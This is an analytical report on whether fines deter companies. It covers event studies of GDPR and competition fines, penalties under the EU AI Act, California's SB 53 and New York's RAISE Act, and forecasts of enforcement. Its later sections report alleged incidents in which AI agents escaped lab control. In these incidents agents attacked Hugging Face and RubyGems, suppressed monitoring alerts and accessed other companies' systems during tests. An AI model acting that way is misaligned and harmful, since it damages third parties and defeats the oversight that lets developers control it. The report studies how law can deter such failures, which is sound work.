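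Complaints can also change what companies do. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb complained about 500 sites that used OneTrust's banner software. By August, 42% had fixed the problem, apparently without a fine. Noyb had written to the owners first, which gave them an inexpensive way to resolve the matter.

The French data is probably the best evidence that GDPR fines change the conduct of companies that were not fined. But it is a before-and-after comparison from a year when banners were also improving elsewhere. One co-author also works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines matter.

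### How share prices react

An event study estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measures how far they depart from that pattern around a particular date. Langus and colleagues used this method to study raids, Commission decisions and court judgments in EU competition cases. Their sample covered 58 decisions, and about four-fifths of the observations were cartel cases. For each event, they estimated the normal pattern from 101 trading days ending about a month earlier.

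In the final version, published in 2013, a surprise inspection reduced a company's share price by 2.9% on average and an infringement decision reduced it by 3.6%. Court judgments had no statistically significant effect. The whole case cost a company between 3.0% and 4.6% of its market value, and the fine accounted for at most 8.9% of that loss. A company worth €10 billion would lose up to €455 million, and the fine would account for at most about €40 million of that.

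The three economists suspected that most of the rest was profit that investors expected the company to lose once the illegal practice ended. If so, exposing and stopping a breach costs a company far more than the fine. But they did not observe the practices ending, and the fall could also reflect legal costs, damages claims or a worse reputation. The fine's share of the fall is also uncertain, since the 2010 draft had put it at between a quarter and a third. The result may also apply less well to technology companies, because a dominant company can often find another way to favour its own products, whereas a cartel usually collapses when its members are caught.

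*The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) covers only dominant companies. It uses share prices from 18 cases between 1990 and 2014, excluding Google's because they were still in court. Only Commission decisions had a consistent effect on share prices. Shares fell by 1.3% over the day of the decision and the day after, and by 5.6% when measured from 20 trading days earlier, which suggests that news had leaked.

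Over the two days, shares in the four companies with above-average fines rose by 1.3%, while shares in the other 14 fell by 2.0%. Large fines tend to go to large companies, which can absorb them more easily.

Over 11 days around the decision, companies that were only fined lost 3.7%, while those also given specific instructions about their conduct lost 8.4%. Ocepek therefore recommends giving such instructions more often. The recommendation is plausible, but the larger figure comes from only two companies, and the Commission may give detailed instructions mainly in its most serious cases.

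GDPR fines seem to affect share prices only briefly. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, examined 25 announcements from 2019. Shares fell by almost 1% on average over the first four trading days, but the effect had disappeared ten days after the announcement. The study tested ten time windows and focused on the one with the largest fall, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

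They also estimated that companies lost an average of €1.2 billion in market value, far more than the average fine of about €17 million. Well over half of the total loss came from Alphabet, which lost €19 billion after France fined Google €50 million. Many things move Alphabet's shares in any week, and a loss that disappears within days costs the company very little. In *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms*, Pulcini (2026) also found that reactions to fines above €1 million varied considerably between companies.

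Investors may react more to the original problem than to the fine. In Motoki and Pinto's study of 62 data breaches, summarised by the University of East Anglia, companies under stricter data protection rules lost up to 5.3% more than others in the five days around a breach's announcement. The researchers thought investors were anticipating lawsuits and fines. If so, the share price would already include much of the expected fine when a regulator imposed it, and an event study of the fine would understate its effect.

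### Fines, inspections and combined measures

Criminologists have more direct evidence, because they measure offences and intentions to offend. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on laws, punishments and inspections. The table gives their main results from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Some studies reported correlations and others reported the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so the two kinds of number are not comparable.

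| Measure | Type of result | Results combined | Average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| Punishments, including fines | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Punishments, including fines | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | below 0.001 |
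| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Punishment on its own had no clear effect, but the studies were too few and the results too uncertain to show that it does not work. Regulatory policy had a big effect in one group of studies and none in the other. Combined measures had a more reliable effect, but it was small, with a correlation of 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation in offending.

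The same team's later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies and reached much the same conclusion. It recommends regular inspections with some education or cooperation, as part of a mix of measures.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, labels corporate deterrence "Ineffective" on the basis of the 2014 review. That rating is too harsh. For regulatory policy, the site's summary uses the 18 correlations that showed no effect and leaves out the eight group comparisons that showed a large one. It also omits combined measures, which had the most consistent results.

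The review is a limited guide to technology fines. Nearly four-fifths of its results came from the United States, and they covered subjects ranging from pollution to workplace safety. Weaker studies also tended to find more deterrence. For example, those without statistical controls found a larger effect from punishment, perhaps because they counted the effect of bad publicity as part of the effect of the penalty.

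### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

Critics often say that large companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. Proton made this argument by comparing Google's €403 million location fine with 55 hours of Alphabet's revenue. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which was written before the GDPR, quotes an older version of the argument from the legal scholar Black: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option."

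Measuring a fine in days of revenue shows whether a company can afford it, but in Becker's model a fine deters a breach only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains from the breach. If Google's use of location data had earned it an extra €50 million in total, a certain and immediate fine of €403 million would have left it €353 million worse off, however rich Alphabet is. A small company could profit from a breach that cost it a year's revenue in fines if the breach had earned it twice that amount.

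The critics may still be right about the location fine, but for a different reason. Under the chances and delays in the previous section's main example, a €403 million fine has an expected penalty of about €45 million, or around six hours of Alphabet's revenue. The breach would have been profitable if Google gained even slightly more than that. Nobody outside the company knows what it gained, and the gain can't be worked out from the DPC's headline figure.

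Treating a fine as a price also assumes that the company can pay it and carry on as before. An order to stop removes that option, at least in principle. Kirkwood reported that after the DMA decisions, Johannes Reck, chief executive of the travel site GetYourGuide, asked for "recurring fines that make compliance the better deal". Periodic penalties could do this if the Commission is willing to impose them on a company that has only partly complied.

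Publicity about violations probably works better on companies whose customers can easily leave, which is rarely true of a dominant search engine. The French regulator once made Google announce on its search homepage that it had broken the law, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* suggests that this may hurt a very large company more than a fine. Share prices have fallen only briefly after GDPR fines, which gives little support to this view.

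Damages claims could cost a company more than the fine, because every customer or competitor that lost money can sue. After a final Commission decision, they no longer have to prove the breach. In 2010, Langus and colleagues described such claims as extremely rare in the EU, so they probably explain little of the share-price falls in that sample. Claims may matter more in newer cases, but event studies cannot separate their effect from that of the profit a company loses by obeying an order.

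Regulators can also change what a company does before it breaks any rule. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's DPC that it planned to train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC asked it to pause, and Meta later improved its plans (Linkomies, 2025, *Are data protection fines effective?*). The DPC did not fine Meta in this case, although Meta already had more than €1 billion of unpaid Irish fines and knew that the DPC could impose another.

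## Penalties in AI safety laws

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind leading chatbots, under the EU AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's AI safety law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer the size of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the maximum European fine is about $2 billion, while the maximum Californian penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

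Both governments should be able to collect fines from the biggest developers. It is less certain that they will find out about a breach inside a laboratory, or that the penalty will exceed what the company gained from it.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, gives four grounds:

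- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- not carrying out a measure the Commission has requested
- not giving the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate

Luxembourg's regulator lost its €746 million fine against Amazon because it had not examined whether the company was at fault. The AI Act states the fault requirement explicitly, so the Commission would have less excuse for making the same mistake.

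The €15 million cap matters most for small developers. Article 101 does not set a lower cap for small businesses, so a company with €50 million in annual turnover could be fined up to 30% of that turnover.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, but only when explaining how to set the amount, and the only power it lists is to impose fines. If the Commission cannot impose daily penalties, it would have to go through another full procedure to fine a company again for ignoring an order.

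The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for imposing fines. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

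The regulation has no rule on payment during an appeal, so the EU's general rule applies, under which the company must pay provisionally or give a bank guarantee. The time limit for collection supports this reading. The Commission has five years to collect a fine after it becomes final, and that period stops running if a court suspends payment. This provision would make little sense if every appeal suspended payment automatically.

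National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules under Article 99. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance company Sorena. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

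Collection of these fines will depend on national procedure. In France, a company would normally owe the money while it appealed. In Ireland, if AI fines are treated like data protection fines, it would owe nothing until a court had ruled. The EU has given its most important AI safety fines to the authority with the better collection record, but a company fined for a prohibited practice could still delay payment for years if it is based in a country where fines aren't due until a court rules.

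### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

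Its penalties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *BPC Code § 22757.15*, such a company can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident
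- does not follow its own safety framework

The fine for one violation therefore cannot exceed 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The section does not explain how to count violations. A framework missing for 30 days could count as one violation or 30, and a court will probably have to decide.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only by suing, so a company owes nothing until a court rules or the company settles. California will therefore have few announced fines that courts later cancel, but it may also bring few cases.

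New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to cut those amounts to $1 million and $3 million. The attorney general can sue companies that fail to file the required reports or that make false statements. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

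| Law | Maximum penalty | Who acts | When the company has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15m | European Commission | By the deadline in the decision, in cash or with a guarantee |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of turnover or €35m | National authorities | Depends on national law |
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | California's attorney general | After a judgment or settlement |
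| RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for later violations | New York's attorney general | After a judgment or settlement |

Congress could override both state laws. In November 2025 a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a provision in the annual defence bill that would have done so, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them.

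### How large the penalties are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute, and at that rate it would be $68 billion a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Time in which Anthropic earns it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act maximum for general-purpose models | $2.04 billion | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
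| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |

The European maximum depends on turnover in the year before the decision, so timing matters a lot for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $170 million, one-twelfth of the current figure. A slow investigation could therefore raise the maximum by more than enough to offset the delay, although the profit from the breach might also grow.

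A $2 billion maximum penalty deters much less than its size suggests, because the expected penalty is about $280 million, or a day and a half of revenue. This estimate assumes the same chances and delays as the €100 million fine in the earlier deterrence example, and 3.5% interest during the appeal.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Bonta alleges in the complaint that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the platform over two and a half days in July. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California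 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California is relying mainly on older laws. In its complaint, the state alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also alleging deceptive practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

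The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The following amounts are illustrative and assume that both defendants are liable for every violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
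| Each user misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

A claim about misleading the public could therefore produce a much larger total penalty than SB 53 normally would, even though the penalty per violation is 400 times smaller. California is also seeking to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a court agreed and could calculate those profits, OpenAI would not profit from the breach, however low the penalty.

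California may care less about the money than about changing how OpenAI works. Bonta wants a judge to order new practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Google and Anthropic have also reported that their models got into other companies' systems during tests, which partly supports this reply, but OpenAI did not address the claim that it misled people about its safety. The nuisance claim looks harder for California to win. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and did not affect its other customer-facing services, so the state has to rely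 partly on harm that has not happened yet.

OpenAI may have violated SB 53 as well. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the watchdog is right, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for each violation.

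### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had given documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI rules. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

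In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act covers what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems written for planned trials and does not clearly cover a model that escapes from a closed test.

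The Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In the same article, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that it remains unsettled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing.

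The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would achieve little if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over. But the companies' reading fits the wording of the exemption better, and courts tend to interpret penalty provisions strictly. If the Commission fined a company for conduct in a test, the dispute could easily last as long as the Google cases, which took seven and eight years.

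A second problem is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for earlier conduct. To avoid that objection, the Commission could look for a breach that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company was still using.

Fining a company for a misleading answer to the October requests would avoid most of the timing problem, and the Commission would not have to prove that the escape itself was illegal. The Commission has not accused either company of giving such an answer. But a misleading answer would be easier to prove than a badly run experiment, which makes it a better basis for an early fine that courts are likely to uphold.

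### What the penalties assume

A penalty deters a breach only if the company expects that:

- someone will detect the breach
- a penalty will follow
- the penalty will survive in court
- payment will come soon enough to matter
- the cost will exceed the gain

The record of technology fines supports some of these assumptions much better than others, and AI development changes several of them.

Detecting violations is the most doubtful part of enforcing these laws. In May some of OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The organisation that runs it noticed the damage at once, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. The public did not learn who was responsible until September, when OpenAI confirmed that its systems were involved, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

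A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report with the AI Office over RubyGems. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay, but is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI did tell the office about Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents.

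*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently largely decide what to report and when. Outsiders cannot see an unsafe experiment that never leaves a company's servers. The chance of detection may be close to 100% for a missing public document, fairly high for an attack on another company, and very low for a problem that stays inside the laboratory.

The small number of leading developers makes supervision easier. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before its powers took effect. That would be far too few to supervise millions of websites, but it might be enough to get to know a handful of companies well.

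Employees are probably the best source of information about what happens inside AI developers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at these companies, but those who sue over retaliation can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). That gives little financial protection to an employee who expects to lose a valuable job. Compensating whistleblowers for lost pay might do more to help detect violations than raising the maximum penalty.

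Regulators may take years to penalize even a breach they know about. The Commission took 28 months to fine Google after opening its DMA case. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in a fine in April 2029. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, so there will be no penalty if the attorney general declines to sue for political or budgetary reasons.

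In closed cases, the Commission's competition fines on Microsoft, Google and Qualcomm kept 87% of their value in court. The first AI Act fines will probably lose a larger share, because judges have not yet interpreted the Act's main terms. OpenAI has had one fine annulled in Italy on jurisdictional grounds. The AI Act avoids that problem for general-purpose models by putting the Commission in charge of enforcement across the EU. Appealing also carries some risk for companies, because the Court of Justice can increase a fine.

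For the largest developers, the assumption that a penalty will be paid is the least worrying one. Many of the leading ones are based in California, so its courts can enforce a penalty without help from abroad. In Europe, these companies would not want to lose their paying customers, and a bank guarantee would protect the Commission if a developer went bankrupt during its appeal.

A fine would be harder to collect from a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download and has no offices, bank accounts or customers in Europe. Such a company could ignore a fine much as Clearview has. Withdrawing the model would not work well either, because people would keep the copies they had downloaded.

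The penalty for skipping a costly safety measure can easily be smaller than the gain. Suppose a company earning $17 billion a quarter promises to finish certain safety tests before it releases a model, and that the model would add 10% to its revenue. Each week of testing costs it about $130 million in sales. Skipping a week of tests would break the company's own framework, for which California's SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected European penalty of $280 million exceeds two weeks of lost sales, but not three. The company would lose less in profit than in sales, so the European penalty might deter it from skipping a somewhat longer period of testing, but the Californian maximum is less than a hundredth of one week's lost sales.

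The possible harm is also far larger than the penalty. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Even if a $1 million penalty were certain, it would be smaller than the expected harm from any breach that raised the chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of the penalty were 30%, that threshold would fall to 0.03 points.

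Some AI accidents could cause more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of being sued deters companies too little. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. The AI Act and SB 53 partly address it by penalising companies that fail to take precautions, even before anyone is hurt. But the penalty has to be high enough to make the precaution worth taking, and SB 53's penalties are often too low.

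### Remedies other than fines

The AI Office can evaluate a model and have the company restrict, withdraw or recall it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings. The Commission's procedural rules let it keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears on a first look to have broken the law.

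Losing the European market could cost a company far more than a fine. If the EU provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a complete ban on its products would cost the company about $37 million a day in sales, and the lost sales would equal the maximum fine after 55 days. The losses would begin immediately and the company could not recover them by delaying the case, so the threat of a ban avoids most of the weaknesses of fines.

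A ban also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, so the Commission has a reason to use it rarely. A company might persuade judges to suspend a ban, as TikTok did in Ireland, by arguing that nobody could calculate the damage. A ban on one model may not last. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggested that regulators could instead cut a model's internet access until the company solves its safety problems.

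Market restrictions have less effect on a model that a company uses only internally, because there are no sales to restrict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the Act's strongest power may do little against the kind of incident that prompted the first inquiry. An order about how a company runs its tests, like the one California is seeking, would address the problem more directly.

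Disclosure duties help with detection and provide evidence for other cases. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone. Companies therefore have an incentive to stay silent, because honest reports give their opponents more to use against them. A lower penalty for companies that report their own problems promptly would reduce that incentive. Complete immunity would go too far, since a company could then cause serious harm and escape punishment by being the first to mention it.

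From 2027, a California state agency must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and combined, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This protects sensitive details and may encourage reporting, but it also means that customers and investors can't use the report to avoid a careless developer.

Civil liability has an advantage over a capped fine because the company pays more when the damage is greater. Victims also have their own reasons to sue, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator's priorities. But they have to identify the developer and prove what went wrong, and the RubyGems case shows that identifying the developer alone can take months.

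Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI developer could escape liability by saying that it did not want an accident, or whether a court should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach would be much better for safety, because nearly every developer could truthfully say that it did not want an accident. The directive compensates individuals, so a business such as Hugging Face would have to use other laws.

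Compulsory insurance could help compensate victims of AI accidents when the developer cannot afford to. But insurers currently have few past accidents to learn from and, like regulators, struggle to tell which laboratories are careful. Insurance therefore looks more useful for moderate losses, such as a hacked business, than for a catastrophe that might bankrupt the insurer too. It would work better if insurers could inspect a developer's tests before setting the premium.

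### When a modest penalty is enough

A $1 million penalty can be adequate if the law mainly requires a company to publish something. Suppose a safety framework costs $300,000 to prepare. Anyone can check whether it is on the company's website, so the chance of a penalty for not publishing it might be 90%. The expected penalty is then $900,000, three times the cost of complying, so a larger fine would change little.

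Companies have less reason to spend years fighting small penalties. Meta, for example, accepted a €17 million Irish fine but contested much bigger ones. Laws with small penalties may also be easier to enact. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and New York's governor accepted the RAISE Act only with much lower penalties than the legislature had first approved.

A company may also fear the publicity more than the $1 million penalty. The law firm Steptoe lists loss of goodwill among AI users as a possible consequence of breaking SB 53. Losing goodwill could matter to AI developers because business customers can often switch to a rival model, though it would probably matter less if every leading developer had similar problems.

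The argument is weaker when the information would seriously damage the company. An incident report costs little to write, but it could delay a profitable release or lead to a lawsuit worth billions. A company that cared only about money would risk a $1 million penalty to avoid that, particularly if it thought nobody would find out. The transparency duty is the same as for a harmless report, but the gain from breaking it is thousands of times larger.

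SB 53 also goes beyond transparency by penalising companies that do not follow the frameworks it requires them to write. A company can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones, and vaguer promises cost less if customers do not read the framework closely. Much of the law's force therefore depends on what companies choose to put in their frameworks.

Other laws can partly make up for SB 53's modest penalty. If a company publishes a specific safety promise that is false, a state can sue it for misleading the public, and the Unfair Competition Law could then bring penalties far above $1 million. SB 53's penalty might therefore be effective simply by getting companies to make public statements that courts can hold them to.

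## Forecasting whether AI developers will comply

The European Commission will probably open a formal case against an AI developer soon, but it is unlikely to have finally collected a fine from one by the end of 2030. The chance is about 6%, based on the rough estimate below. Developers could be obeying or breaking the AI Act whether or not a fine is collected, so forecasts are more useful when they separate four events: a regulator opens an investigation, it announces a fine, it finally collects the money, and the developer complies with the law.

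### Writing a question for each event

A forecasting question needs a clearly defined event, a yes-or-no outcome and a named source that will settle it, according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe cites a market on who would perform at the Super Bowl as an example of what can go wrong. People traded more than $47 million in that market on one site alone. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, and traders disagreed about whether she had performed.

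Questions about AI fines can go wrong in the same way unless they state what does not count.

| Event | Example question | What settles it | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | Will the Commission open formal AI Act proceedings against OpenAI before July 2027? | Commission announcement | Requests for information, model evaluations |
| Fine announced | Will the Commission fine OpenAI under Article 101 before 2029? | The decision | Preliminary findings, fines under other laws |
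| Fine collected | Will the Commission hold at least part of that fine, with no appeal left, at the end of 2030? | Court records and accounts | Provisional payments, bank guarantees |
| Conduct meets the law | Will OpenAI publish a risk tier for loss of control for every major model it releases in 2027? | OpenAI's safety reports | A promise to publish one later |

Model evaluations belong in the last column because the Commission's procedural rules treat them separately from proceedings that may lead to a fine, as CMS explained when the rules were in draft. A case can also end without a fine if the company offers commitments that satisfy the Commission. The answer to the second question would then be no, even if the company changed a lot. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this arrangement to EU competition law, where such commitments involve no formal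 finding of a breach.

The fourth event is the hardest to turn into a forecasting question, because no outsider can see everything a developer does. The question can instead ask about a duty that anyone can check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet California's SB 53, sets risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control, so a forecaster can look for the tiers when a model comes out. Forecasting whether a court will find a breach mostly means forecasting what regulators and judges will do.

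### Existing forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a forecast specifically about fines under the AI Act. The closest is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In May 2026, the question's 11 traders put the chance of an enforcement action against a leading AI developer that year at 63% (Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*). A fine or a formal investigation would count, but so would a formal request for information.

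The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic such requests in October, so the question should probably resolve as yes. That could be disputed, because the criteria require a public announcement and the requests became known through the press. No formal case or fine had followed by early December.

Other public questions cover neighbouring events:

- Manifold's *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* stood at 26% in May 2026, with one trader. It asks about a privacy fine above $100 million by the end of the year. Ireland is not in the G7, so a fine from OpenAI's lead privacy regulator in Europe would not count.
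- Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40% in June 2026, with five traders. It covers legal orders on security or safety grounds before 2027, whether or not the company broke a rule.
- Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) closed at 35%, with 85 forecasters. It asked whether the Commission would designate a model as posing systemic risk by the end of 2025, which would only have settled which duties applied.

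*Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025), a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, covered a single law and a single quarter. The Commission fined X that December, but under the Digital Services Act, so that fine did not count. On a related question about the size of the largest GDPR fine before 2031, the median answer from five forecasters was €2.62 billion, more than twice the current record. The forecast could be right even if the regulator had not collected any of the fine by then.

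These questions do not cover compliance with SB 53 or whether a fine is finally collected, and none is a survey of experts. The Manifold prices are also from before the Hugging Face attack in July, so they are not current estimates.

### How long cases take

Past cases give a better idea of the timing.

| Case | Opened | Fined | Time to fine | Fine to final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months | None reported |
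| X, DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | None reported |
| Google, DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | None reported |
| Google, Android | April 2015 | July 2018 | 39 months | 8 years |
| Google, advertising technology | June 2021 | September 2025 | 51 months | None reported |
| Google, shopping search | November 2010 | June 2017 | 79 months | 7 years |

The three cases under the newer laws, which like the AI Act set out duties in advance, were the fastest. But a list of fines leaves out the investigations that never led to one.

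The DMA cases avoid this problem because the Commission opened five investigations on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple in one case and Meta in another after 13 months, and closed a second Apple case, about browser choice, without a fine. It fined Google in the other two after 28 months. Two of the five investigations led to fines within two years, and four within two and a half.

Appeals usually take longer than investigations. Of the six closed competition cases used earlier to measure how much of a fine courts uphold, five were appealed, and those lasted between three and a half and eight years. Only Microsoft's 2013 fine, which the company accepted, was final within two years. These figures understate the delay because they leave out the slowest cases, such as Intel's, which dates from 2009 and is still open.

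American states can act faster. On 30 September 2026, California's attorney general said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He sued OpenAI 47 days later, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, but has not announced a suit against Anthropic.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the question is whether the Commission will fine at least one developer under Article 101 by the end of 2028, and hold at least part of the money with no appeal left by the end of 2030. The chance is a product of three probabilities:

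P = P(case opens) × P(fine, if a case opens) × P(collected, if there is a fine)

The company can accept the fine, or it can appeal and lose in time. If *a* is the chance that it accepts and *b* is the chance that an appeal fails by the end of 2030, then:

P(collected, if there is a fine) = a + (1 − a) × b

The four inputs are judgments, based on the record where possible:

1. The Commission opens a case by mid-2027: 85%. Bloomberg has reported that it is preparing two.
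2. It announces a fine by the end of 2028: 35%. That is slightly below the two in five from the DMA cases, because no court has interpreted the AI Act's main terms.
3. The company accepts the fine: 15%. Large technology companies nearly always appeal against large fines, but the first AI Act fine could be small, and Meta accepted one of €17 million.
4. If the company appeals, it has lost for good by the end of 2030: 5%.

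The chance of an announced fine is then 0.85 × 0.35, or 30%. The chance of collecting it in time is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 19%. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that a fine is both announced and collected in time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opens | 85% | 70–95% | 5–6% |
| Fine announced | 35% | 15–60% | 2–10% |
| Company accepts | 15% | 5–40% | 3–13% |
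| Appeal lost in time | 5% | 1–10% | 5–7% |

The result is 0.6% with every input at its lowest value and 26% with every input at its highest. It depends most on whether the Commission issues a fine and whether the company accepts it.

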